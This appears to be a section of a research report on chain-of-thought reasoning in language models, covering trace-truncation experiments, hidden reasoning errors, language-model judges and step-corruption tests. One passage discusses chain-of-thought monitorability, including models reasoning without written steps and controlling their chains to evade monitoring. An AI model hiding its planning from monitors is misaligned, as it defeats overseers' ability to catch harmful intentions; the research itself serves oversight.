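*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of whether the content of the steps matters. The test used five open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, with questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA.

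The model first answers a question with a full chain of thought, which the researchers call a reasoning trace. They cut this trace after 10% of its tokens, 20%, and so on. They then give the model the question again with a partial trace, followed by a marker that ends the reasoning, and let it produce a single token. The most likely answer letter counts as its answer, as it did for Hendrycks and colleagues on MMLU. With an empty trace, the model answers directly. The instruction is the same at every point, so the difference in answers between an empty trace and a full one comes from the text of the trace.

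Accuracy rose as the models got more of the trace. On GPQA Diamond, the five models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% with no trace and between 49.0% and 73.1% with all of it. On MMLU-Pro, the range rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. To find out what in the trace raised accuracy, Ballon and colleagues replaced it with three other texts of the same length. The table gives the change from the empty trace, in percentage points, across all models and both benchmarks.

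| Text before the answer | What it shares with the real trace | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The full real trace | Everything | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | Length and vocabulary | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace from another question | Length and general style | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | Length | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Random tokens can replace filler in the split above. The smallest gain from a real trace (18.1 points) is much larger than the largest gain from random tokens (4.2), so by this split most of the gain comes from the content of the steps. Random tokens are an even stranger input than dots, so the usual caution about unusual inputs applies.

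The trace from another question is a useful check because it has the length and style of real reasoning. It still didn't help, and in some cases it did a lot of harm, possibly because it supported an option letter that was wrong for the new question. This makes it hard to argue that ordinary-looking text helps simply by giving the model more computation.

The shuffled traces test whether steps help by bringing relevant facts into context. They keep the words of the original trace but not its statements, and they preserved some of the benefit. Part of that benefit may come from useful terms and part from the answer itself, because if a trace about colchicine mentions option C twelve times, the shuffled version does too.

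The same problem affects the main result. A trace often states its conclusion near the end, and a model that reads "so it must be C" only has to copy the letter. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace, which could be because the calculation is completed late or because the answer appears late. "Relevant content" could therefore mean the working or just the answer. Repeating the experiment with every mention of the answer removed would help to distinguish the two.

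The experiment measures how useful a finished trace is to a model that reads it. Something else could have helped the model while it was writing. It might have used the extra computation to work out the answer internally and then written the answer down, and the finished trace would still beat all three substitutes. Random and borrowed text did not help, which counts against this explanation, but a model may use the extra computation better when it is writing its own text.

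Trace length doesn't settle the question either. If more tokens helped in themselves, we might expect longer traces to come with higher accuracy. Ballon and colleagues found that they came with lower accuracy, but they couldn't control for difficulty, and models probably write more when a question is hard.

In one case, formatting affected the answers. Qwen3-8B put a box command, used to display final answers in maths, in 27% of its traces. The command made the model more likely to choose "A", and the model's accuracy fell sharply between 90% and 100% of the trace. Comparing only the first and last scores would have made its reasoning look less useful than it was.

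Ballon and colleagues also gave a different, usually stronger model partial traces that stopped at points where the original model would have answered wrongly. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model had to answer immediately after 80% of the trace, it repeated the original model's wrong answer 50.2% to 66.1% of the time and answered correctly 16.4% to 24.6% of the time. When it could continue reasoning first, it answered correctly 25.5% to 50.3% of the time.

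Wrong reasoning steps can apparently lead even a stronger model to a wrong answer, and writing more steps helps it recover. The size of this effect is uncertain, because questions that one model still gets wrong after 80% of its reasoning are likely to be hard. The stronger model might have chosen the same wrong option without seeing that reasoning.

This evidence supports the content explanation for these models and these multiple-choice questions. Ballon and colleagues are careful not to claim that the traces faithfully describe the models' internal computation. They also didn't test closed frontier models, whose direct-answering baseline has been changing quickly.

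### When models need fewer written steps

Developers read chains of thought to catch models planning something harmful, but this works less well if a model can plan without writing it down. OpenAI's safety study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore includes "no-CoT capability", or how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, as one of its two main measures. In a benchmark comparison, the direct-answering score reflects the same ability.

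OpenAI measured how well models reason without written steps and how far they can control what they write in their chains of thought. It found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before later training such as reinforcement learning) improves reasoning without written steps, as do some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the models with more control over their chains were no better at evading monitoring.

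Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually give its logarithm, which is the average surprise per token over a text of N tokens:

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P(t_k \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across companies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his log-perplexity figures for OpenAI's main evaluation set: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce important new results in mathematics.

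The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, and the ability to answer without written steps. It argues that improving perplexity consistently leads to more of this ability. The correlation alone can't establish that, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways. People often leave out their working, so to predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to calculate it in a single pass, and training rewards it for getting better at this. This is a plausible mechanism for the link, but not one of the post's findings.

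Architecture can change the number of layers in the fixed-depth argument. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one before the model writes a token. A model with 100 layers that goes through them twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200. L in the formula above then becomes 200, both for direct answers and for each written token. This raises the limit but doesn't remove it, unless the model can keep looping for as long as a question requires.

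Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so looping has not added a huge number of layers. But Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If Fable 5.1 succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks, Astra would succeed on about 90%, and if Fable 5.1 succeeded on 10%, Astra would succeed on about 49%.

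A rise like this changes what an accuracy gain means. Take two invented models on the same questions:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 40% | 80% |
| With written steps | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy gain | 50 points | 15 points |
| Share of direct-answering errors removed | 83% | 75% |

The newer model had fewer errors left to correct and removed a similar share of them, so the 35-point fall in the gain doesn't show that it uses its steps less. It may still rely on the steps whenever it writes them, even on questions it can now answer directly, much as someone who can add up a bill mentally may still read the total off a sheet of paper. The gain reflects how much the model needs the steps, which can differ greatly from how much it uses them.

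The direct score also doesn't show how the newer model got its extra 40 points. The model might do the same calculation internally or have memorised more answers. Pan and colleagues describe a study that tested models on questions that require linking two facts. The models often jumped straight from the first item to the answer without working out the link, and when the researchers removed questions that allowed this, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. Direct answering is a baseline for measuring what written steps add, but a model that answers directly may still be reasoning.

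This makes gains from different years hard to compare. PaLM's large gain on GSM8K in 2022 started from a low score on direct answers, while much smaller models gained nothing. As models improve, the gain on a given benchmark may therefore grow at first and then shrink as direct answers become more accurate.

Models can also reach similar accuracy with different amounts of written reasoning. Inc. Russia mentions earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. Understanding AI reports that Astra can often answer relatively easy problems without a chain of thought but still needs a chain, shorter than earlier models needed, for harder ones. Chain of thought could therefore improve Astra's score greatly on a benchmark of hard problems and hardly at all on a benchmark of easy ones.

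## How often is the answer right and the written reasoning wrong?

In the experiments above, most of the gain came from what the steps said. Useful steps can still be wrong, as in the cancelling chain about Beth's cookies, which reaches 6 through a wrong total and a wrong divisor. To find out how common such chains are, researchers take the responses with a right final answer and count those with at least one wrong step:

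$$\text{hidden error rate} = \frac{\text{right answers with at least one wrong step}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

Published rates range from under 4% to over 50%, depending on the models, the difficulty of the problems and what the checker counts as wrong.

### An early count on school maths

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. Human annotators read its solutions next to a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. For each version of the model, the annotators checked 200 problems it had answered correctly.

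| Training | How one of 96 sampled solutions was chosen | Wrong final answers | Hidden error rate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Rewarded for final answers | Learned scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitating human solutions | Learned scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |

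The first two rows have nearly equal accuracy, at 76.5% and 77.7%. If we count only right answers with no wrong step, the figures fall to 76.5% × 0.802 = 61% and 77.7% × 0.886 = 69%, and the gap widens from about one point to more than seven. The best version in the study, which added reinforcement learning against a learned scorer, got 12.7% of final answers wrong and had a hidden error rate of 3.4%.

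The ranges show how much the two raters disagreed. The low end counts only mistakes that both raters marked, and the high end counts mistakes that either one marked. In the first row, the high end has four times as many flawed solutions as the low end. The general pattern is believable, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

### What counts as a wrong step?

Whether a chain of thought counts as containing an error can depend on the grading rules. For example, one chain might include "8 × 12 = 98 cookies" but then correctly divide 96 by 16. Another might consist only of "The total must be 96, so the answer is 6."

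*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics problems, counts any false claim as an error, even one the model makes while exploring an approach it later drops. It doesn't count a missing justification as an error if the claim is plausible. The chain with the 98 fails under these rules, and the abrupt one probably passes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives a language-model judge a stricter prompt, which lists guessing and skipped steps as flaws even when the answer is right, so both chains would fail.

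Mathematical proofs need a different standard, because a proof often has no separate final answer to match. The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) had to pass any proof that would earn at least five points out of seven, and a small, easily fixed calculation error costs only one point. But they had to fail a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't obviously so, or that left out heavy algebra. *RefGrader* (2025), which has language models grade competition proofs, also uses a seven-point scale, on which a proof with the right main idea and one small but non-trivial flaw gets a 5. A proof can therefore pass with a wrong step in it, so an error rate from proof grading can't be compared with one from GSM8K.

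Even with agreed rules, experts often differ about where a chain goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

### Harder problems hide more errors

Lightman and colleagues had people check reasoning steps on a much larger scale in 2023. They collected more than 800,000 annotations, according to *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026), and used them to train models that score individual steps.

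*ProcessBench* (2024) then introduced a test of step checking with 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% had a mistake in the working on the easiest of the four problem sets. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, both of which contain competition-level problems. It rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was notably worse than the others.

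These models date from 2024 or earlier. The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues tested three more recent ones, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Each model had to write its solutions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step, a hidden error rate of 15.6%.

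Some of these errors may be minor. Under the rules, the first false claim counts even if nothing later depends on it, and Yeadon and colleagues chose not to judge how much each error mattered to the final answer. The labels are also uncertain, since the first author had to settle 16 of the 24 after the human annotations were compared with separate labels from language models.

The answer key can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Grading against such an answer would normally penalize a sound solution and reward one that shares the key's error.

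*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) finds that most errors in flawed solutions to olympiad problems are logical fallacies and guessing, rather than arithmetic slips, which are the easiest errors to catch automatically.

### Handing the checking to a machine

Human experts are slow and expensive, so most step checking now relies on software. A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Uesato and colleagues trained one on 9,856 step labels from annotators, who marked a step correct if the solution had no major mistake up to that point. They also trained an outcome reward model, the learned scorer in the table above, using only whether the final answer was right. To their surprise, its scores for individual steps agreed better with the annotators' step labels than with the outcome labels used to train it. They warn that this result may be specific to GSM8K.

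Process reward models tend to do worse on problems unlike those they were trained on. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, on ProcessBench, existing ones generally failed to carry over to problems harder than those in GSM8K and the competition set MATH. General language models prompted to criticise each step often did better. A process reward model can also miss flaws in a solution as a whole, because it scores steps one by one.

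A general model used in this way is called a language-model judge. The prompt defines what counts as an error, so the rules are easy to change. But the judge's assessment of a chain can depend heavily on what else is in the prompt, especially whether it includes the reference answer.

Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges the physics solutions, with and without the right answer. Without it, the judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.637. This is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of clean ones they passed, and guessing gives 0.5. Their balanced accuracy rose to 0.796 when the prompt included an answer it described as known to be correct. But they caught more errors only in solutions with wrong answers, flagging 30 percentage points more of them. They flagged about 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, though the margin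 of error for that difference includes zero.

The researchers then kept each solution the same and gave seven of the judges a false reference answer. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the rate of flagging fell by 66 points, to 39 points below the rate with no reference answer. When it contradicted an error-free solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the judge placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning. The prompt included a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

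This is a serious problem for measuring hidden errors with a judge that sees the answer key. It affects the failure labels that Nyandwi and colleagues got from GPT-4o.

Formal proof checkers avoid this kind of suggestion. In a system such as Lean, the solver writes the theorem and proof in a programming language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and theorems already proved. It rejects any step it can't derive, even one that is well known or plausible.

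The weak point is the translation from ordinary language. In the cancelling chain, 4 + 2 = 6, 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 / 12 = 6 are all true. A checker given only these equations would accept them, because the mistake lies in how they relate to Beth's cookies. Someone has to check that the formal statement matches the problem. A formal proof is also separate from the chain of thought, so a model could write a muddled chain and still submit a proof that passes.

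### Scoring a model's most confident reasoning

The hidden error rate classes each chain as either clean or flawed. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a graded score instead in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, and only for the chains a model is most confident in. They argue that the quality of the average chain matters less because real systems often choose an output by confidence.

They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, GPQA and CommonsenseQA. Each model wrote 16 chains per question. To measure confidence in a chain r, the researchers take the tenth of its tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and average those probabilities:

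$$C(r) = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{low}}|}\sum_{t \in T_{\text{low}}} P(t)$$

They leave out the other tokens because most of them are predictable in any chain, good or bad. They then rank all of a model's chains on a benchmark together and keep the top 10%.

GPT-4o-mini judged 50 chains from this group for each model and benchmark. It gave each chain a mark from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. "Faithfulness" here means that the text is consistent and free of unexplained leaps, so it is closer to what this report calls validity. With marks s₁ to s₄, the score for a chain is

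$$\text{reasoning score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d=1}^{4}\frac{s_d - 1}{4}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average over the selected chains, usually multiplied by 100.

Models with similar accuracy often had different filtered scores. On a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 (R1-Distill-7B below) and Qwen2.5-Math both got 63.6% right with greedy decoding, but their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5. Across all benchmarks, 34 pairs of models had accuracies within five points of each other on the same benchmark, and in 28 of those pairs the filtered scores were further apart than the accuracies.

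These gaps are easy to misread as differences in how well the models reason. The averages over six benchmarks show why:

| Model | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Reasoning score, all chains | Filtered score, top 10% | Accuracy, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 68.2 | 77.1 | 88.5 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 | 77.4 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 73.2 | 68.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 56.4 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 49.8 |
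| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.9 | 63.1 | 79.9 | 70.2 |

R1-Distill-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning have almost the same reasoning score over all their chains, and the difference of 18.8 points appears only after the filter. On the competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math had the higher score over all chains, 79.5 against 74.8. The filtered score therefore mostly shows whether a model's confidence is higher for its better chains, as Pathak and colleagues also say. This is useful to know when choosing outputs by confidence.

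A chain can also score low when its reasoning is correct. One of Phi-4-Reasoning's high-confidence chains was for a problem about how many pages a day Frank reads if he finishes a 249-page book in three days. It correctly divided 249 by 3 to get 83, then repeated phrases about producing the final answer for some 8,600 characters. The repeated words were easy to predict, which raised the measured confidence. The judge gave the chain 5 for factuality but 2, 1 and 1 on the other criteria, for an overall score of 31 out of 100.

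The selected chains also include wrong answers. On average, about half of Qwen2.5-Math's most confident chains were wrong, against fewer than a quarter of R1-Distill-7B's, which may explain part of the gap between the two models' scores. GPT-4o-mini also saw the reference answer when it gave its marks, as did the judges who were swayed by it in the physics study. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a right answer comes with wrong reasoning. To measure that from the same data, the researchers would have to keep only the right answers, hide the reference answer from the judge, and count false steps separately from repetition.

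### Coherence that doesn't follow accuracy

If process measures carry information that accuracy lacks, they shouldn't simply rise and fall with it. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, compared six measures for seven models on 975 questions from four datasets. Four of the measures depend on final answers:

- correctness, which is ordinary accuracy;
- consistency, or how often repeated runs give the same answer;
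- robustness, or how often a right answer survives rewording of the question;
- efficiency, which combines correctness with the number of tokens.

These four measures correlated with one another at 0.57 to 0.93. Some of that correlation comes from how the measures are defined, since robustness covers only questions the model got right and the efficiency formula includes correctness. With correctness held constant, the correlation between robustness and efficiency fell from 0.57 to about zero.

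Another measure, local logical coherence, had no significant correlation with any of them. Its correlation with correctness was −0.08. The software splits a response into sentences, and a small classifier decides whether each sentence contradicts the one before it. The coherence score is 1 minus the average share of contradictory pairs.

Şenol and colleagues conclude that coherence adds information beyond final answers. A noisy measure would produce the same result, because random error in a measurement pulls correlations towards zero:

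$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. We would expect to observe a correlation of 0.22 between coherence and correctness if their true correlation were 0.5, correctness had no random error, and the coherence measure had a reliability of 0.2. The study can't rule this out, because it has only 28 data points, one for each model on each dataset, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.44 to 0.29.

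Noise alone probably doesn't explain the coherence scores, though, because all seven models scored higher on StrategyQA than on GSM8K, which random error would rarely produce. Still, what the measure picks up may have little to do with sound reasoning. A one-sentence response automatically scores a perfect 1 because it has no neighbouring pairs of sentences. The cancelling chain should also score 1, because no neighbouring sentences contradict each other, while a model that writes "Wait, that's wrong" and fixes a mistake could lose points. Phi-2, a small model with the lowest accuracy of the seven, had the highest coherence.

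So the lack of correlation is weak evidence that the coherence scores carry independent information about reasoning. A much better test would be to compare the scores with human step labels and to repeat the scoring on fresh responses to measure its reliability.

### Do judges reward good writing?

A judge might also give high marks to text that merely reads like good reasoning. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 solutions where the marks from its grader, ProofGrader, clearly differed from experts' marks. ProofGrader tended to give too much credit to proofs with polished frameworks and technical vocabulary. In one, Google's Gemini built an elaborate argument around a height function without checking that the paths in it don't cross, which the proof required. ProofGrader runs on OpenAI's o3, and it made the most grading errors on o3's own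 solutions, 28.9% of them.

Pathak and colleagues partly answer this objection with a blind comparison, in which GPT-4o-mini's marks were within one point of a human's 78% of the time and the two sets of marks had a rank correlation of 0.73. The 78% is less impressive than it looks, because two people picking marks from 1 to 5 at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time. The correlation is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini and the humans marked by similar standards, though the humans also saw the reference answer and might have favored the same polished prose.

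They also tested whether the filtered score predicts how much better a model's most confident chain is than a random one. The correlation was 0.49 when GPT-4o-mini marked these chains and 0.37 when the marker was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from a different company. In a separate check that controlled for length, variety of vocabulary and repetition, the correlation was 0.31, so the score is unlikely to be only a measure of style. Still, none of those controls would detect a well-written argument with a gap in the middle, like Gemini's.

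Polished text can mislead a process reward model in a different way. When Pathak and colleagues used one to score all the maths chains, Phi-4-Reasoning came first despite repeating itself, because each repeated sentence was acceptable as a step. The general judge marked the repetition down. How far to trust a judge depends on how well it has found known errors in chains with right answers, and on the physics solutions, having the answer key did not make judges better at finding them.

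### A valid chain can still be idle

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) shows a model's solution to a problem about two sisters planting flowers. The working is correct and ends with 10 / 2 = 5 flowers each, but the next line gives the final answer as 6.

Here the steps lead to 5 but the model wrote 6, so the mismatch is easy to see. If the model had written 5, the solution would have earned the point and passed every check in this section, even though the 5 could have come from the same source as the 6 rather than from the steps.

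Step checking looks only at the text, so even a perfect checker can't tell the sound chain about Beth's cookies from the guessing chain. It can confirm that the 96 is correct, but not whether the model needed it to reach the answer. A judge that tries to pick out the steps that mattered has the same problem, because it sees only the same text.

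## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

An experimenter can test whether the model needed the 96 in the sound chain about Beth's cookies by changing the number and checking whether the answer changes with it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for such tests in 2023 with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut chains short, added mistakes to them and reworded them, and found signs that larger models often relied less on what they had written. Despite the paper's title, these tests measure whether the answer causally depends on the chain rather than whether the chain is faithful.

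### Five ways to edit a chain

The simplest edit is to cut the chain short and make the model answer from what is left. If accuracy falls when the cookie chain stops after "8 dozen", the missing text was helping, but the drop doesn't show how. The text may have supplied a calculation, given the model more tokens to compute with, or stated the answer.

To corrupt a chain, the experimenter replaces a correct step with a wrong one, such as "8 × 12 = 112 cookies". Accuracy falls if the model relies on the step, but it can also fall because the unusual line disrupts the model's output. The experimenter can therefore check whether the model gives the answer that follows from the error. With 112 cookies that answer is 7, so a 7 is better evidence that the model used the step than another wrong number would be.

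Paraphrasing a step changes its words but keeps its meaning. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something in the original wording, such as a familiar format or information that a human reader would miss. If accuracy holds, the model may be using the step's meaning or ignoring the step.

If accuracy falls when an experimenter deletes a step, the model couldn't recover what the step contributed from the rest of the text. Often the model can recover it, so a step can be useful even if deleting it doesn't lower accuracy. For example, if the deleted step gave 96 as the product of 8 and 12, the model may just multiply them again.

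To resample a step, the experimenter goes back to the point just before it and has the model continue from there many times. If these continuations succeed less often than continuations that keep the original step, the step was better than what the model usually writes at that point. The model writes all of the text itself, so nothing in it should look out of place. The method takes a lot of computation, since 50 continuations at each step of a 300-step chain make 15,000 runs.

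### The last line of the chain

Many chains in maths benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 6." *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examined how much this line affects corruption tests. Garcia split worked solutions to GSM8K problems into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, by adding one to numbers or swapping operations. The model read the question and the edited chain, then gave an answer.

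The table shows the design applied to the cookie problem, with every number in the corrupted part raised by one. The accuracies are for Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, on sets of 100 to 500 GSM8K problems.

| What the model reads | Cookie example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | No chain | 6% |
| Full chain | "… 96 / 16 = 6. The answer is 6." | 97% |
| First third corrupted | "Five batches of 3 dozen make 9 dozen. …" | 98% |
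| Middle third corrupted | "… 9 × 13 = 97 cookies. …" | 97% |
| Last third corrupted | "… 97 / 17 = 7. The answer is 7." | 21% |
| No answer line | "… 96 / 16 = 6." | 96% |
| No answer line, last third corrupted | "… 97 / 17 = 7." | 92% |
| Conflicting answer line | "… 96 / 16 = 6. The answer is 7." | 28% |

Corrupting the last third of the chain lowers accuracy by 76 points, apparently mostly because this also changes the line that states the answer, and the model repeats the wrong line. Without that line, the same corruption lowers accuracy by only 4 points, and the largest drop (6.3 points) comes from corrupting the middle third. The first five rows therefore don't show that the model uses only the end of the chain.

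The 19-fold reduction is a rough estimate. The 95% interval around the 4-point drop runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the reduction could be from about 11-fold to 95-fold. Garcia gives the sample size for the 76-point drop as 100 problems in some places and 300 in others. Garcia also describes removing the answer line, but the tables indicate that this run replaced it with a placeholder sentence.

Placeholders can themselves distort a model's answers. One of them, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence removed much of this effect, but the model's accuracy on uncorrupted chains still fell from 60.6% to 27.3%. Garcia therefore looked separately at the 76 problems that the model got right in both formats. On those, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the answer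 line and by 10.5 points without it.

In the conflicting-answer test, the working is correct but the final line is wrong. For example, the working might lead to 6 while the final line gives 7. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the final line's answer on 63% of problems. The rate was 69% when the model had written the working itself, so the effect isn't limited to other people's solutions. The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but only 2% when it was in a header before the question.

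Larger models followed the wrong line much less often. In the same version of the test, Qwen 2.5 followed it 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Microsoft's Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time, so size can't be the only factor. Without an answer line, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got every problem right, and no corruption lowered its accuracy by more than two points. Garcia didn't test closed frontier models, but the trend gives little reason to expect them to simply copy a wrong last line.

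Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the working. Another experiment with Qwen 2.5-3B varied the two separately:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted working | 95% | 2% |

The answer line affects accuracy more than the written steps do. When the answer line is right, corrupting the steps lowers accuracy by only 5 points. But when the answer line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40%, which would be unlikely if the model barely used them. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

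Garcia proposes three controls for future corruption tests. The first is to measure accuracy on the question alone. If a model does about as well without the chain, corrupting the chain won't change its answers, and the test can't show much about the steps. The second is to record where the answer appears in the chain and repeat the test with it removed. The third is to corrupt every part of the chain, since a drop in accuracy at one position is hard to interpret without results from the others.

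A set of 60 synthetic problems illustrates the third control. The early steps of their chains record the quantities in the problem, and the last steps don't restate the answer. Phi-3-mini scored 80% with intact chains, 3% after Garcia corrupted the first third, and 70% after Garcia corrupted the last third. The first third holds the numbers the model needs to work out the answer, but not the answer itself, so the result looks more like ordinary dependence on the steps. Garcia instead counts it as further evidence that corruption tests locate the text of the answer.

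These experiments mostly test how a model reads a finished chain. But when Garcia stopped two Qwen models while they were writing chains, the right answer was rarely available after only the first step, so the models probably used the later steps to find it.

### How much does one step help?

Corruption puts text into the chain that the model might never have written. Resampling avoids this, and it also gives a natural way to measure how much a step helps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Let s be the question and everything the model has written before the step, and let a be the step. Then

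$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where V(s) is the chance of success if the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the chance of success if it continues from s with the step added. The experimenter estimates both by letting the model finish the chain many times and counting the successes.

Suppose a weak model has written "Four batches of 2 dozen make 8 dozen." It continues from there 50 times and answers 6 in 30 of them. The experimenter then adds "8 × 12 = 96 cookies", and the model answers 6 in 45 of 50 continuations. The estimated advantage is

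$$\hat{A} = \frac{45}{50} - \frac{30}{50} = 0.30$$

With 50 continuations on each side, this estimate could easily be off by 0.16 in either direction. Du and colleagues also use 50, so they look for lasting shifts in the success rate along the chain instead of testing every step separately. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it moved the chance of success by more than 0.1.

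Success can mean reaching the correct answer, or reaching the same answer as the original chain. Du and colleagues mostly use the second meaning, which lets them also study how a model reaches a wrong answer. In maths solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Solutions to hard competition problems nearly always contained at least one such step, while solutions to easier problems often had none.

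A model may need a step that has zero advantage. If a model multiplies 8 by 12 correctly every time, its chance of success is the same just before it writes 96 as just after, but the answer may still depend on the 96. Du and colleagues also point out that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage. They see this as a reason to use the measure on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where success is uncertain.

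Every continuation includes the rest of the model's reasoning, so a high chance of success at the first step may only mean that the model will reliably work out the answer, step by step, whenever it tries. This weakens Du and colleagues' inference that thinking helps mainly because more problems are in effect solved before the response begins. They base it on the share of chains with a high chance of success from the first step, which rose from 24% to 61% when thinking was turned on.

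Advantage can also show that a prompt has made the outcome almost certain. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a hint about the verdict. The share of chains with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it.

### Can a reader pick out the steps that matter?

In one geometry solution, two sentences read like routine self-checks. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94% because it had found a wrong sign.

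Du and colleagues tested whether language-model judges could identify consequential steps from the text. They compared the judges' ratings of each step with the consequential steps found by resampling. They also calculated a noise ceiling, roughly the best score any judge could get given the random error in the labels. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but the ceiling was still nine times its score on the main test set.

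Training helped a great deal for chains with wrong answers. The researchers trained models, which they call critics, on resampling results from other problems, then checked the 0.5% of steps that each critic ranked highest:

| Final answer of the chain | Top-ranked steps that were consequential | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

In chains with wrong answers, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer. A critic can learn to spot that step without following the argument, which may explain some of the critics' success on these chains. In chains with right answers, the critics missed most of the consequential steps. Bigger critics did little better than small ones. That could be because the text holds little information about which steps matter, as Du and colleagues suggest, or because the critics needed more training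 examples.

Developers face the same difficulty if they use step scores from process reward models to judge which steps helped, because these models also work from the text.

### Other maps of a chain

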